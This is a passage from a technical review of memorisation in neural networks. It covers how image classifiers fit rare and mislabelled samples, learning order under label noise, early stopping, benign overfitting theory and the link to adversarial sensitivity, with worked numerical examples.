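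Feldman and Zhang also found evidence about where memorisation happens. They trained a network on all of CIFAR-100, froze every layer except the last, and retrained only the last layer on random subsets. Test accuracy was as good as the full network's, but the number of images with memorisation scores above 0.25 fell from 18,099 to 38. The frozen layers had already trained on every image, including those later withheld from the last layer. Evidently these layers had mapped the memorised images close to others with the same given label, so a new last layer could classify them without training on them. This is evidence against a look-up confined to the last layer, though it does not show which of the earlier layers memorise the images.

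Memorising a rare sample can also help with new samples that do not closely resemble it. *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) studies a linear model in which each sample contains a few features and its label is the sum of their values, plus noise. Suppose a training sample with label 10 contains a common feature with value 3 and a rare feature found in no other training sample. The other samples already fix the common feature's value, so the model can fit the label only by assigning the rare feature a value of 7. It can then predict correctly on new samples that combine this feature with other rare ones, even if they never occurred together in training. With noise, any error in the label carries over to the rare feature's value, and the expected squared error on new samples with t such features is at most about σ²t, where σ² is the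 noise variance.

They then trained networks to add three handwritten digits, and included characters from Omniglot, a collection of many alphabets, with each character appearing only once in training. Networks that processed each image separately before combining the results could handle new samples with two of these characters if they had memorised the training data. Networks did much worse if a strong penalty on large weights had prevented memorisation, or if they processed all three images as a single input. The linear model fits the rare sample with one weight, which enters the same sum as all the others, so there is no separate mechanism for that sample.

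### Larger networks

Lukasik, Nagarajan and colleagues (2023), in *What do larger image classifiers memorise?*, measured how memorisation changes with network size. They trained ResNets, a widely used family of convolutional networks, with 8 to 110 layers on CIFAR-100. The average memorisation score rose up to 20 layers and then fell slightly. By 20 layers the networks fitted almost every training sample, so the first term of the score could rise no further, while their accuracy on unseen samples kept improving with depth. On ImageNet the networks never fitted all their training data, and the average score rose with size throughout.

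The average does not show that some samples' scores rose with network size while others fell. Larger networks had more samples with scores close to 0 and more with scores close to 1. Lukasik and colleagues found that scores kept rising with depth for 17.5% of CIFAR-100 images if they ignored changes below 0.05, and for 29.8% if they ignored changes below 0.1. These shares are rough because the scores were estimated from 400 networks of each size, of which about 120 had not seen a given image, so a score near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.05.

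Many of the images with rising scores were ambiguous or mislabelled, such as a "sunflower" that also shows a bee. When the largest network had not trained on these images, its predictions for them were arguably as reasonable as the given labels. The scores probably rise because better networks more reliably recognise what such an image shows, which makes them less likely to predict the given label without having trained on the image. A high score can therefore be a sign of good generalisation that conflicts with the label.

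Lukasik and colleagues also tried distillation, in which a small network learns to match the outputs of a large one instead of the given labels. It lowered memorisation and raised accuracy on unseen samples. Of the images whose memorisation scores fell in a 32-layer network, 97.2% were of the kind whose scores rise with depth, so distillation mostly removed the memorisation of doubtful labels. This can be reconciled with Feldman's theory, which does not require memorising such labels if the rest of the data supports better ones.

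### Training that suppresses memorisation

Becker and colleagues also used their random-label prediction head, an extra output layer that learns a random label for each sample, to suppress memorisation. They added a penalty that grows as the head assigns a higher probability to the sample's random label. The penalty changes only the layers that feed the head, and pushes them to discard features that identify individual samples.

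On the full ImageNet dataset, the penalty raised test accuracy by 1.5 percentage points to 68.5%. When 10% of the labels were wrong, the penalty made the network fit fewer of the wrong labels, while accuracy on correctly labelled training images stayed high. But on CIFAR-100, the penalty lowered test accuracy even when it was weak. Becker and colleagues attribute part of this loss to test images that are near-copies of training images. They also found that the penalty helped on ImageNet only when they trained on a large part of the dataset.

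The effect was severe for rare classes in ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet with deliberately few training images for some classes. The network no longer learned classes with fewer than 80 images, while results for larger classes were mixed. This agrees with Feldman's prediction that accuracy falls most on rare data, although a class with dozens of images is far less rare than a subpopulation with one.

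The penalty is also imprecise. When Becker and colleagues applied it to the last of 12 layers, random labels became easier to predict from layers 2 to 6, so some of the memorisation had moved there. The head's accuracy in predicting a sample's random label also has almost no correlation with the sample's memorisation score (0.08 on CIFAR-100). The head measures how easily the network's features distinguish a sample from others, whereas the memorisation score measures how much the network needed the sample to predict its given label, so a typical image of a cat can be easy to distinguish and still have a memorisation score of zero.

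Private training offers another test of whether networks need memorisation. Differential privacy guarantees that adding or removing one training sample barely changes the probability of any outcome of training. If a network trained without the sample predicts a label with probability p, one trained with it predicts that label with probability at most eᵋp + δ, where ε and δ set the strength of the guarantee. For the picture with p = 0.12, setting ε = 1 and a tiny δ limits this probability to about 0.33, so the memorisation score is at most about 0.21. Feldman cites results in which the same networks reached 92.8% accuracy on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, with normal training and 82.7% with private training.

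In *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) examined which samples lose the most accuracy under private training. This training limits the length of each sample's gradient, then adds random noise to the update. Typical samples have thousands of similar gradients that together outweigh the noise, but a rare sample depends on its own. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, accuracy was nearly the same for usual and unusual test images after normal training, but much lower for the unusual ones after private training.

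They also analysed a two-layer network mathematically, but compared only upper limits on the two error rates, which suggests but does not prove that rare data suffers more. Their experiments used ε = 8. Since e⁸ is about 3,000, the formal guarantee would allow a memorisation score of almost 0.88 for the picture with p = 0.12. The damage to unusual images must therefore come from the clipping and noise themselves, which evidently suppress memorisation far more than the guarantee requires.

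### Telling wrong samples from rare ones

Samples with the same memorisation score can differ in ways that affect how the network fits them. A cat labelled "dog" and a correctly labelled horse of a kind that appears only once can both score 0.9, but only for the cat must the network override the answer it would normally give. *SoK* points out that a learner cannot statistically distinguish the two kinds of sample during training. Researchers have tried to separate them using additional information.

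One approach is to check whether a memorised sample helps the network classify test images. Only 964 of the 18,099 high-scoring images in CIFAR-100 passed Feldman and Zhang's test. The rest may still be useful, because the test set often contains no images that a rare sample could influence. A subpopulation with a frequency of 1 in 50,000 has an average of 0.2 images in a test set of 10,000, so there is an 82% chance that it has none.

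The C-score sometimes helps separate mislabelled samples from rare ones with correct labels. When Jiang, Zhang and colleagues removed the training samples with the lowest C-scores from SVHN, accuracy improved until they had removed about 10,000, then declined. They explain that mislabelled samples tend to rank lowest, followed by rare ones with correct labels. On CIFAR-10, which has fewer wrong labels, removing the lowest-ranked samples was no better than removing random ones.

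The predictions of networks that have not seen a sample can help show whether it is mislabelled or just rare, but not reliably. If the networks nearly all agree on another label, the given one looks wrong, and if their answers vary, the sample is probably just rare. This test would fail for the horses against the sky that networks took for aeroplanes. Xu and colleagues describe a similar case in CIFAR-100, a plate that looks very much like an apple. Its label is correct, but to fit it a network has to override the resemblance to apples, as it would for a mislabelled apple. Xu and colleagues suggest that such samples are harmful in adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to mislead it. Including all the atypical training images lowered a network's accuracy on typical test images from 92% to 85% in that setting, while standard training showed no such harm.

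## When outliers are fitted during training

Networks that end up fitting every training label usually fit the mislabelled samples last. Early in training, such a network still classifies a cat labelled "dog" as a cat.

### The usual order

Arpit and colleagues concluded in 2017 that networks learn simple patterns before they fit random labels. They trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 20% to 80% of the labels randomised. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before training accuracy became high, then fell as the networks fitted the random labels. They also found that dropout, which switches off random neurons at each training step, could make it harder for networks to fit random labels, with little loss of accuracy on real data.

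In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) followed the mislabelled samples during training. They trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers on MNIST for 200 epochs, drawing the wrong labels evenly from the other nine digits. The figures below are averages over ten random starts.

| Noise rate | Mislabelled samples classified as their true label, epoch 5 | Epoch of best test accuracy | Epoch by which half the wrong labels are fitted | Best test accuracy | Test accuracy, epoch 200 |
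|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96.3% | 5.6 | 18.2 | 97.3% | 85.5% |
| 40% | 95.7% | 4.9 | 20.1 | 96.5% | 65.9% |
| 60% | 93.8% | 4.1 | 20.9 | 94.8% | 43.0% |
| 80% | 82.8% | 3.1 | 23.2 | 86.3% | 20.0% |

At epoch 5, the networks reproduced at most 3% of the wrong labels. They recovered the true label even at a noise rate of 80%, where it is still the most common label for each digit (20% of samples, compared with about 9% for each wrong label).

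Liu, Lin and Jaggi (2021), in *Understanding Memorization from the Perspective of Optimization via Efficient Influence Estimation*, argue that networks learn easy and difficult samples at the same time but at different speeds, rather than in strict sequence. When they trained a small network on MNIST with 20,000 random labels, accuracy on the randomly labelled samples rose slightly even in the first epochs. They also measured how far each sample's gradient points along the gradient of its whole batch, and randomly labelled samples scored higher than easy ones throughout. However, samples with large gradients tend to score higher on this measure because each sample's own gradient is part of the batch gradient.

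### Why normal samples usually come first

Each sample pulls on the weights through the logit of every class. For one class, the gradient from sample i is

gᵢ = (pᵢ − yᵢ) ∇h(xᵢ).

Here pᵢ is the probability that the network assigns to the class, and yᵢ is 1 if the class is the sample's given label and 0 otherwise. The vector ∇h(xᵢ) lists how much the logit changes with a small change in each weight. The label affects only the first factor, the error, while ∇h depends on the picture. Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin (2023), in *On Emergence of Clean-Priority Learning in Early Stopped Neural Networks*, prove that similar inputs have similar ∇h in very wide two-layer networks at the start of training.

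Suppose m samples each have a gradient of length 1. The sum of the gradients has length m if they all point the same way and √m if they are at right angles to one another. For 5,000 samples, these lengths are 5,000 and about 71. A small step along the sum lowers one sample's loss in proportion to 1 + (m − 1)c, where c is the average cosine between its gradient and the others. With 5,000 samples and c = 0.01, this is about 51, compared with 1 for a sample whose gradient is at right angles to all the others. The loss on normal samples therefore falls much faster than the loss on such an outlier, even when the normal samples' gradients agree only weakly.

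Chatterjee proposed this explanation in *Coherent Gradients* (2020). Measurements in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) support it, since the gradients of correctly labelled samples agreed with one another more than those of mislabelled samples did. Liu, Lin and Jaggi found the same difference on MNIST between easy samples and randomly labelled ones.

The gradients from other training samples do little to help a network fit an atypical sample, and they work against fitting a mislabelled one. For example, a network might train on ten similar pictures of cats, nine labelled "cat" and one labelled "dog", and start by giving each of ten classes a probability of 0.1. Each correctly labelled picture has an error of 0.9 on the cat logit, so together the nine push it up with a strength of 8.1, while the mislabelled picture pushes it down with a strength of 0.1. The network therefore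 learns to call all ten pictures cats.

Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin show that, with two classes, if the summed gradient of the mislabelled samples points in exactly the opposite direction to that of the correctly labelled samples of the same true class, gradient descent moves in the direction it would take with all labels correct, but in shorter steps. At a noise rate of 40%, the first step is a fifth as long. The loss on mislabelled samples should rise during this stage, and it did when they trained a network to distinguish sevens from nines in MNIST. Its error on the mislabelled digits climbed from 50% towards 100% before falling.

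When all the labels are random, there is no correctly labelled majority at the start. In *Neural Network Memorization Dissection*, Gu and Tresp (2019) found that networks trained on random CIFAR-10 labels made little progress for several epochs and then fitted them quickly, whereas the same networks improved at once with true labels. They attribute the slow stage to gradients that partly cancel, and suggest that it ends when the network has learned to map pictures with the same given label to similar activations, so that their gradients again point in similar directions. If so, networks fit even random labels partly in groups, which would help explain why Attri and Guth's networks needed fewer epochs when the randomly labelled set was larger.

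### How mislabelled samples catch up

The correctly labelled majority loses its advantage as its errors shrink. Suppose the network now gives a "cat" probability of 0.95 to each of the nine correctly labelled cats and 0.98 to the mislabelled one. The nine errors of 0.05 add up to an upward push of 0.45 on the cat logit, which is less than the downward push of 0.98 from the mislabelled cat alone.

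If the ten pictures were identical, training would settle on a cat probability of 0.9 for all of them, where nine errors of 0.1 balance one of 0.9. But the mislabelled cat differs from the others, and changing weights that respond only to those differences does not affect the predictions for the other nine. Training can therefore lower the cat logit for the mislabelled picture through these weights, while the correctly labelled pictures keep the response to shared features roughly unchanged.

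This is why gradient agreement cannot explain all of training. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) points out that the argument holds only at the beginning, when the network misclassifies most samples. Later, a small set of difficult samples strongly influences the overall gradient. In the experiment with sevens and nines, the total gradient from correctly labelled samples started out 1.5 times as long as that from mislabelled ones, and the ratio had fallen to about 1 by the time test accuracy peaked. The assumption that the two gradients are exactly opposite must fail after that, because if it held, the network could never fit the wrong labels.

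Maini and colleagues examined this later phase layer by layer in 2023. They trained a ResNet-9, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the labels wrong, and computed the gradients from correctly labelled and mislabelled samples separately. Between epochs 15 and 20, the two gradients were about the same length in every layer. Since the mislabelled group was a ninth as large, each of its samples contributed about nine times as much on average. The two gradients also pointed in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity below −0.75 in all layers for most of epochs 10 to 30.

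Maini and colleagues describe these as the epochs in which the network learned the mislabelled samples, but its accuracy on those samples stayed below 20% until epoch 30 of 50. The measurements therefore mostly cover the time before the network fitted those samples.

Maini and colleagues take the opposition between the two gradients as a sign that fitting wrong labels may harm what the network has learned from correct ones. The measurement doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because whenever the total gradient is close to zero, its two parts must be nearly equal and opposite, whatever the network is doing with the mislabelled samples. The ten cats would show the same pattern near their balance point. As Maini and colleagues acknowledge, an average over a whole layer also can't show whether the two groups affect the same neurons. The opposition is still evidence against the simple account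 that wrong labels train one layer and correct labels train the rest.

### When wrong labels come first

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, report the reverse order. Their main task is modular addition, in which a network receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and outputs their sum, minus 113 if the sum is 113 or more. They trained two-layer networks on half of the 12,769 possible pairs, some labelled with wrong answers. Each training step used the whole training set (full-batch training), so one epoch was one step. Accuracy on the wrong labels rose before accuracy on the correct ones, with several training algorithms and noise rates. A network would match fewer than 1% of these wrong labels by chance, so it must have been fitting them.

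Liu and Lu also report the effect on MNIST, but chance explains the figures there. A network that classifies 2.86% of the pictures correctly gives a wrong digit for the other 97.14%. If the wrong labels are spread evenly over the nine other digits, the network's answers will match them on about a ninth of that 97.14%, or 10.79% of all the pictures, without its having learned any of them. The last column below shows the result of this calculation for each case.

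| Noise rate | Steps | Correct labels matched | Wrong labels matched | Wrong labels matched by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 2.86% | 10.87% | 10.79% |
| 5% | 2 | 46.29% | 6.47% | 5.97% |
| 20% | 1 | 2.89% | 10.75% | 10.79% |
| 20% | 2 | 48.09% | 5.71% | 5.77% |

After one step, the network did worse than chance on the true digits, so the MNIST result is not evidence that networks fit wrong labels first on images.

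Liu and Lu measured how fast a full-batch step lowers each group's loss, divided by the number of samples in the group. At the start, both groups improved, and the mislabelled samples improved faster. They attribute this to the mislabelled group being smaller, but size alone can't explain it. If n gradients of equal length are unrelated, the squared length of their sum grows in proportion to n, so dividing by n gives the same speed for small and large groups.

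The structure of the addition table is another possible reason. For any first number, each answer occurs exactly once in the table, so two correctly labelled samples with the same first number never share a label. A wrong label, however, can match the correct label of another sample with the same first number. At a noise rate of 30%, a correctly labelled sample shares both its first number and its label with an average of 0.15 other training samples, while a mislabelled one shares them with 0.5. Gradient agreement may therefore favour the wrong labels until the network has learned the rule. At a noise rate of 80%, the averages are closer (0.4 and 0.5), which is consistent with Liu and Lu's observation that the wrong labels have a larger lead at lower noise rates. They did not test this explanation.

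Liu and Lu expect small batches to weaken the effect, because each batch contains different wrong labels and the steps that help one batch do not help the next. Batch size probably matters less than the task, since many small steps through the training set add up to roughly the same change as one full-batch step if the step size is small. The same principle can then explain both orders. In MNIST, thousands of pictures of a digit share their general look and their label, so agreement favours the correct labels from the start. In modular addition, samples with the same answer have little in common that an untrained network can use.

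### How much of the noise reaches the predictions

The fraction of wrong labels that a network reproduces is a poor measure of memorisation when many of them can match by chance. Baygorrea and Gomes use a measure that avoids this:

I(Ŷ; Ỹ | Y) / H(Ỹ | Y),

where Y is a sample's true label, Ỹ its given label and Ŷ the network's prediction. The denominator is the uncertainty about the given label that remains when the true label is known. With 20% wrong labels spread evenly over nine classes, it is about 1.36 bits per picture. The numerator is the part of this uncertainty that the prediction removes. If the network calls every cat "cat" regardless of its given label, the measure is 0, and if it reproduces every given label, the measure is 1.

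In the MNIST experiments, the measure was below 0.01 after one epoch. It reached 0.5 around epoch 20 at a noise rate of 20% and around epoch 34 at a noise rate of 80%, and ended between 0.91 and 0.95. On test images with newly drawn wrong labels it stayed close to 0, as expected, because the network had never trained on those labels.

The information measure's advantage over simple counting is clearest when wrong labels follow a pattern. In one variant, 40% of the samples of each digit carried the label of the next digit. After one epoch, the networks reproduced 21% of these wrong labels, but 19% would be expected without any memorisation, because the networks gave the next digit's label to many samples whether or not they were mislabelled. The information measure was close to zero, at 0.003.

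Otherwise the measure added little, since it stayed close to the lowest value that the training accuracies allowed. It can also detect samples whose predictions depend on the wrong label without matching it. At a noise rate of 80%, the networks predicted neither the true nor the given label for 36% of mislabelled samples around epoch 16, but for only 3% by the end of training. For many samples, the networks apparently stopped predicting the true label before they began predicting the given one.

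Baygorrea and Gomes also trained networks with every label wrong. The networks reached 0.5% accuracy on the test set, far below the 10% expected from guessing, because a network can still use labels that are always wrong to learn which digit a picture is not.

### When stopping early helps

If a network learns the general pattern before it fits the wrong labels, stopping training between the two, known as early stopping, should give better predictions. In the MNIST experiments, test accuracy was between 12 and 66 percentage points lower after the last epoch than at the best one.

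Finding that epoch does not require clean labels. One method is to check accuracy on held-out samples whose labels are as noisy as the training labels. With 5,000 such samples, Baygorrea and Gomes came, on average, within 0.8 points of the best accuracy at every noise rate. Another method, Label Wave, needs no held-out samples. It counts how many training samples change their predicted label from one epoch to the next, and stops training when this number first reaches a minimum. The best version of Label Wave came within about 1 point of the best accuracy.

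In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) found that some networks do not need early stopping. They trained networks to distinguish 2,800 cats from 2,800 dogs, and added 1,400 automobiles labelled "cat" or "dog" at random. Smaller and shallower networks became worse at distinguishing cats from dogs as they fitted the automobiles. Larger, deeper convolutional networks reached their best test accuracy only after fitting every automobile, and lost almost no accuracy afterwards. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová saw the same pattern when they randomised the labels of cats and dogs instead.

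The MNIST networks that lost so much accuracy were fully connected and were trained with more wrong labels. Randomising 20% of the labels over two classes makes only 10% of them wrong, which may explain part of the difference.

To show that such behaviour is possible in theory, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová analysed kernel methods, which predict from a weighted sum of similarities between a new input and the training samples. For inputs with many dimensions, the table of similarities between training samples behaves like

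μ₁²C + μ⋆²I.

The matrix C compares the contents of the samples and allows the method to learn a shared rule. The identity matrix I links each sample only to itself, so it allows the method to fit a wrong label with hardly any effect on other predictions. If a share ε of the labels is random, early stopping helps only when

μ₁/μ⋆ > [π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1]^(−1/2).

For ε = 0.2, the threshold is about 0.83. Below it, predictions keep improving until the method has fitted every label. At the threshold, the fully trained method is more accurate than any other kernel in the family, no matter when that kernel's training is stopped. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová do not know whether deep networks learn something equivalent, but their analysis shows that fitting noise late in training need not damage the shared rule.

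### What learning order reveals about computation

A single mechanism can produce two phases of training. When Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin trained kernel methods on sevens and nines with 40% of the labels wrong, test accuracy also rose and then fell. A kernel method uses the same formula for every sample and has no layers or neurons to set aside for exceptions. The order in which it learns samples comes from how strongly their gradients align, and the same could be true of a deep network.

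For image classifiers, the order of learning shows what the network can already do when it starts fitting wrong labels. At epoch 5, the MNIST networks gave most mislabelled digits their true label, so the normal computation already worked for these images. Later training might have added an override, a look-up or many small changes to shared weights, but the accuracy curves would be the same in all three cases.

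The modular addition networks fitted wrong sums before they had learned to add, so this fitting cannot have begun as a correction to a correct answer. Liu and Lu could still recover an almost perfect addition rule from the weights later, even at a noise rate of 80%.

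## How the learned function changes around an outlier

A trained network can classify one mislabelled training picture of a cat as a dog and still recognise nearly every other cat. A model small enough to solve by hand can also fit one mislabelled example and be right almost everywhere else, without a narrow spike in its learned function at that example.

### A linear model with ten wrong labels

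In a simple example, 100 training samples have labels of +1 or −1, and ten of the labels are flipped. Each sample has a shared feature, equal to its true label, and a private feature, which is 1 for that sample and 0 for every other. The model predicts the sign of a weighted sum of the features.

Many sets of weights give all 100 samples exactly their given labels. Gradient descent on the squared error, starting from zero, reaches the set with the smallest norm, meaning the smallest sum of squared weights. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) describes this as well known. If the weight on the shared feature is w, a clean sample's private feature must supply the missing 1 − w in favour of the true label, and a flipped sample's must supply 1 + w against it. The sum of squares is therefore

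w² + 90(1 − w)² + 10(1 + w)²,

which is smallest at w = 80/101 ≈ 0.79. The sum is then about 36.6. A pure look-up, with w = 0, would have a sum of 100.

| | From the shared feature | From the private feature | Total in favour of the true label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean training sample | +0.79 | +0.21 | +1 |
| Flipped training sample | +0.79 | −1.79 | −1 |
| New sample | +0.79 | 0 | +0.79 |

The model classifies every new sample correctly, because a new sample's private feature was absent from training and so has zero weight. For a flipped sample, the shared feature still adds 0.79 in favour of the true label, but the private feature outweighs it. Setting the private weights to zero would make the model predict the true labels of all ten flipped samples. None of the 100 training predictions would change if the shared weight were set to zero instead.

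On these tests the model combines a normal computation with an override, but it has no separate mechanism for exceptions, because clean samples have private weights too and one formula produces all the weights. A sample can have a private weight without being memorised. Each clean sample has a memorisation score of 0, because the model still predicts its label when trained without it, whereas a flipped sample has a score of 1.

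With n samples and k flipped labels, the shared weight is (n − 2k)/(n + 1). As long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, this weight stays positive and new samples get the right label.

### When fitting noise costs little

Real features are rarely private to a single sample. Suppose each sample's private part is a random vector of length 1 in 10,000 dimensions. Two such vectors overlap by only about 0.01, so the solution hardly changes. A new sample overlaps slightly with all 100 training samples, which together shift its score by a random amount of about 0.06. This shift is far too small to reverse a score of 0.79, but it would be larger in fewer dimensions.

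Fitting noisy labels exactly while losing little or no accuracy on new data is called benign overfitting. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when the smallest-norm fit achieves it. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the data along its principal directions, and define two measures of how many directions remain after the first k:

r_k = (Σ_{i>k} λᵢ) / λ_{k+1},  R_k = (Σ_{i>k} λᵢ)² / Σ_{i>k} λᵢ².

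If the remaining variances are all equal, both measures simply count the directions. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least bn, where n is the number of samples and b is a constant. Up to constant factors, noise of variance σ² then adds an error of

σ² (k*/n + n/R_k*).

The first term is the error from noise that ends up in the k* directions with the most variance. The second is the error from noise spread over all the other directions, and it is small only if the effective number of those directions is much larger than the number of samples. Learning the true rule also requires r₀ to be small compared with n.

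In the example, the shared feature has variance 1 and each of the 10,000 private directions has variance 1/10,000. If b is at most 100, then k* = 1 and R₁ = 10,000, so the bracket is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. With only 100 private directions, each of variance 1/100, no k meets the condition, and the added error is at least a fixed fraction of σ².

The condition for benign overfitting is hard to satisfy with infinitely many dimensions. If the variance in the k-th direction is k^(−α) ln^(−β)(k + 1), overfitting is benign only for α = 1 and β > 1. The condition is much easier to satisfy in a finite space with far more dimensions than samples, where a little variance in every direction can be enough.

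*Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term* (2025) gives comparable conditions for linear classifiers. The classes must be far apart relative to their spread along the line between them, and the total variance must be large. The required separation includes a factor of 1/(1 − 2η), where η is the noise rate, so it grows without limit as η approaches one half.

Much less has been proved for neural networks. In *Benign Overfitting without Linearity*, Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett (2022) studied two-layer networks trained by gradient descent on well-separated classes, where an adversary had corrupted a constant fraction of the labels. They proved that these networks can fit every training label and still reach the best achievable test error. However, *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) points out that almost all such results require far more dimensions than samples.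 In CIFAR-10, the training images outnumber the values in each image by about 16 to 1. Bartlett and colleagues caution that their theorem does not directly cover deep networks. Very wide networks behave almost like linear functions of their weights, but the theorem requires independent features, and the features in that approximation are not independent.

Overfitting was certainly not benign for Baygorrea and Gomes's MNIST networks, which lost much of their test accuracy as they fitted the wrong labels.

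### Learning a rule and its exceptions

Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, treat random labels as facts that a network should memorize. In their model, inputs are random vectors. A fraction 1 − ε of the labels follows a linear rule, and the rest are +1 or −1 at random. The learner has to apply the rule to new inputs and recall the random labels, without being told which labels are random.

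A purely linear learner cannot both learn the rule and fit random labels well, whatever penalty it puts on large weights. Its inputs have no features unique to a single sample, so any weight it uses to fit a random label also distorts the rule it has learned.

Kernel methods can do much better. Their table of similarities has the form μ₁²C + μ⋆²I, as in Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's analysis of early stopping. The linear example above has the same form, with μ₁ = μ⋆ = 1. A kernel method therefore behaves as if each training sample had a private feature of size μ⋆, even though the data contain no such feature.

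The ratio μ₁/μ⋆ determines how well a kernel can both learn the rule and recall the facts. With the squared loss, the best ratio is the threshold from that earlier analysis, about 1.03 for ε = 0.1, and a kernel with this ratio also recalls every random label. A kernel with a higher ratio needs a penalty on large weights to reach the same accuracy on the rule, and then fails to recall some facts. One with a lower ratio recalls all the facts but never learns the rule as well. The kernel for random features that use ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, has a ratio of 1.66 and came close to achieving both goals, whereas a kernel with a ratio of 3.25 did not.

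For a fixed share of random labels, the kernels' error on the rule still falls more slowly than the best possible method's, as 1/√n rather than 1/n. Halving the error therefore takes four times as much data instead of twice as much. The slower rate applies with or without a penalty, so exact fitting does not cause it.

Farné and colleagues then tested trained networks on the same kind of task as Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, with 1,228 randomly labelled automobiles among 6,144 images. After training a network, they froze everything except the final output layer and refitted that layer with penalties of different strengths. With features from a trained four-layer network, the output layer that best separated new images of cats and dogs also reproduced all 1,228 automob labels, whereas the best output layer on random, untrained features got many of them wrong.

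The trained features must therefore contain both the rule and the exceptions in a form that one weighted sum can use. This test is easier than one with mislabelled cats or dogs, because automobiles look nothing like either animal. The network could fit the automobiles' labels with features that hardly respond to animals, which would not work for a cat labelled "dog".

### Sensitivity to small changes

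Even when overfitting is benign for ordinary new samples, it can make a model's predictions easy to reverse with small changes to the input. In the linear example, the weight vector has length √36.6 ≈ 6.05, so the smallest change to a new sample that reverses its prediction has length 0.79/6.05 ≈ 0.13. If all 100 labels had been correct, the smallest such change would have had length about 1.

The damaging change adds a little of many training samples' private features, mostly those of the ten flipped samples. The new sample is still not close to any of them, as the nearest is about 1.41 away. A random change of the same length would do almost nothing, typically shifting the score by 0.008 in the version with 10,000 dimensions.

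Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, prove that whenever the smallest-norm linear fit overfits benignly, small deliberate changes to the input can make its predictions wrong, even if the true rule is robust to them. Under suitable conditions, no choice of penalty on the squared weights makes both the ordinary error and the error under attack small.

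Some results apply to every classifier that fits the noise, however it was trained. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) gives conditions on the data under which any such classifier is vulnerable to adversarial attack, and *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) proves that label noise guarantees this vulnerability once the training set is large enough. To illustrate why size matters, suppose all pictures fall into 1,000 equally common groups, and small changes can turn any picture into any other in its group. With 50,000 training samples and a noise rate of 10%, a group contains five mislabelled samples on average, and more than 99% of groups contain at least one. An attacker could therefore turn almost any new picture into one that the model has learned to misclassify.

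This argument explains little on CIFAR-10 because the training images are too far apart. An attack defeated Yang and colleagues' network with changes only a quarter as large as the smallest distance between training images with different random labels. They also trained that network on the original labels, so fitting artificial noise cannot be the main cause of its weakness. The linear example seems to explain better how wrong labels might add to the problem, because the attack in that example succeeds far from any mislabelled sample.

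In its experiments, *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* found that natural label noise harmed robustness less than uniform noise did. Exact fitting is sometimes compatible with robustness. Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, prove that linear classifiers trained on deliberately altered inputs can fit noisy labels and still come close to the lowest possible error, with and without an attack, if the alterations are moderate. Hao and Zhang's result does not contradict this, because it concerns models trained without such alterations.

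### Building a narrow bump

A network with ReLU units can also fit a wrong label by changing its output only in a narrow range. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, describe a construction that uses four units per wrong label. Write σ(z) = max(z, 0), let z be one coordinate of the input, and let ℓ be the width of the bump's flat top, which starts at a:

ψ(z) = σ(z − a + ℓ) − σ(z − a) − σ(z − a − ℓ) + σ(z − a − 2ℓ).

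The first unit starts a rise at a − ℓ, the second stops it at a, the third starts a fall at a + ℓ, and the fourth stops the fall at a + 2ℓ. The resulting function equals ℓ on the flat top and exactly 0 outside the bump.

Suppose a network gives a mislabelled cat a "cat" logit that is 2 higher than its "dog" logit, and the aim is to make it 2 lower. The correction needed is −4, so the output layer multiplies ψ by −4/ℓ. With a = 0.50 and ℓ = 0.01, this factor is −400. If the network's original output is the same throughout this range, the results are:

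| Input coordinate z | 0.48 | 0.495 | 0.505 (the mislabelled cat) | 0.515 | 0.53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | 0 | −2 | −4 | −2 | 0 |
| "Cat" logit minus "dog" logit | +2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | +2 |

The bump depends on only one coordinate, so it affects every picture whose value there lies between 0.49 and 0.52. Fitting many wrong labels without disturbing other training samples requires extremely narrow bumps. Madhow and Wang's proof uses a width ℓ of at most η/(3Λn(n − 1)), where η is the accepted chance of failure and Λ limits how densely the coordinate's values cluster. For 50,000 samples spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a 1% chance of failure, ℓ is about 10⁻¹² and the factor −4/ℓ is about −3 × 10¹². The sides of the bump then have slopes of about that size, whereas the near-copy at a distance of 0.5 needed a slope of only 8.

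The construction divides the bumps among the layers. In each layer, two neurons carry the coordinate forward, and two per class keep running totals of the corrections. For 5,000 wrong labels, ten classes and ten layers, each layer needs 2,022 neurons. These neurons run in parallel with a network that computes the normal answer, and the output layer adds the two results. This would be a clear case of a separate look-up overriding a normal computation.

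Madhow and Wang do not expect trained networks to contain anything like this bump construction, but they use it to study a network chosen at random from all the weight settings that fit the training labels. If a small network can compute the true rule, adding bumps to it gives a network that also fits the wrong labels. A vast number of settings of a larger network compute nearly the same function as this network, and with enough data they outnumber the settings that fit the labels but generalise badly.

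The resulting guarantee is weak when a constant share ε of the labels is wrong, because the bound on the error is then roughly the network's width times ε. For a network 100 neurons wide with 10% wrong labels, the bound is about 10, which is too large to limit the error.

### What trained networks do near their training images

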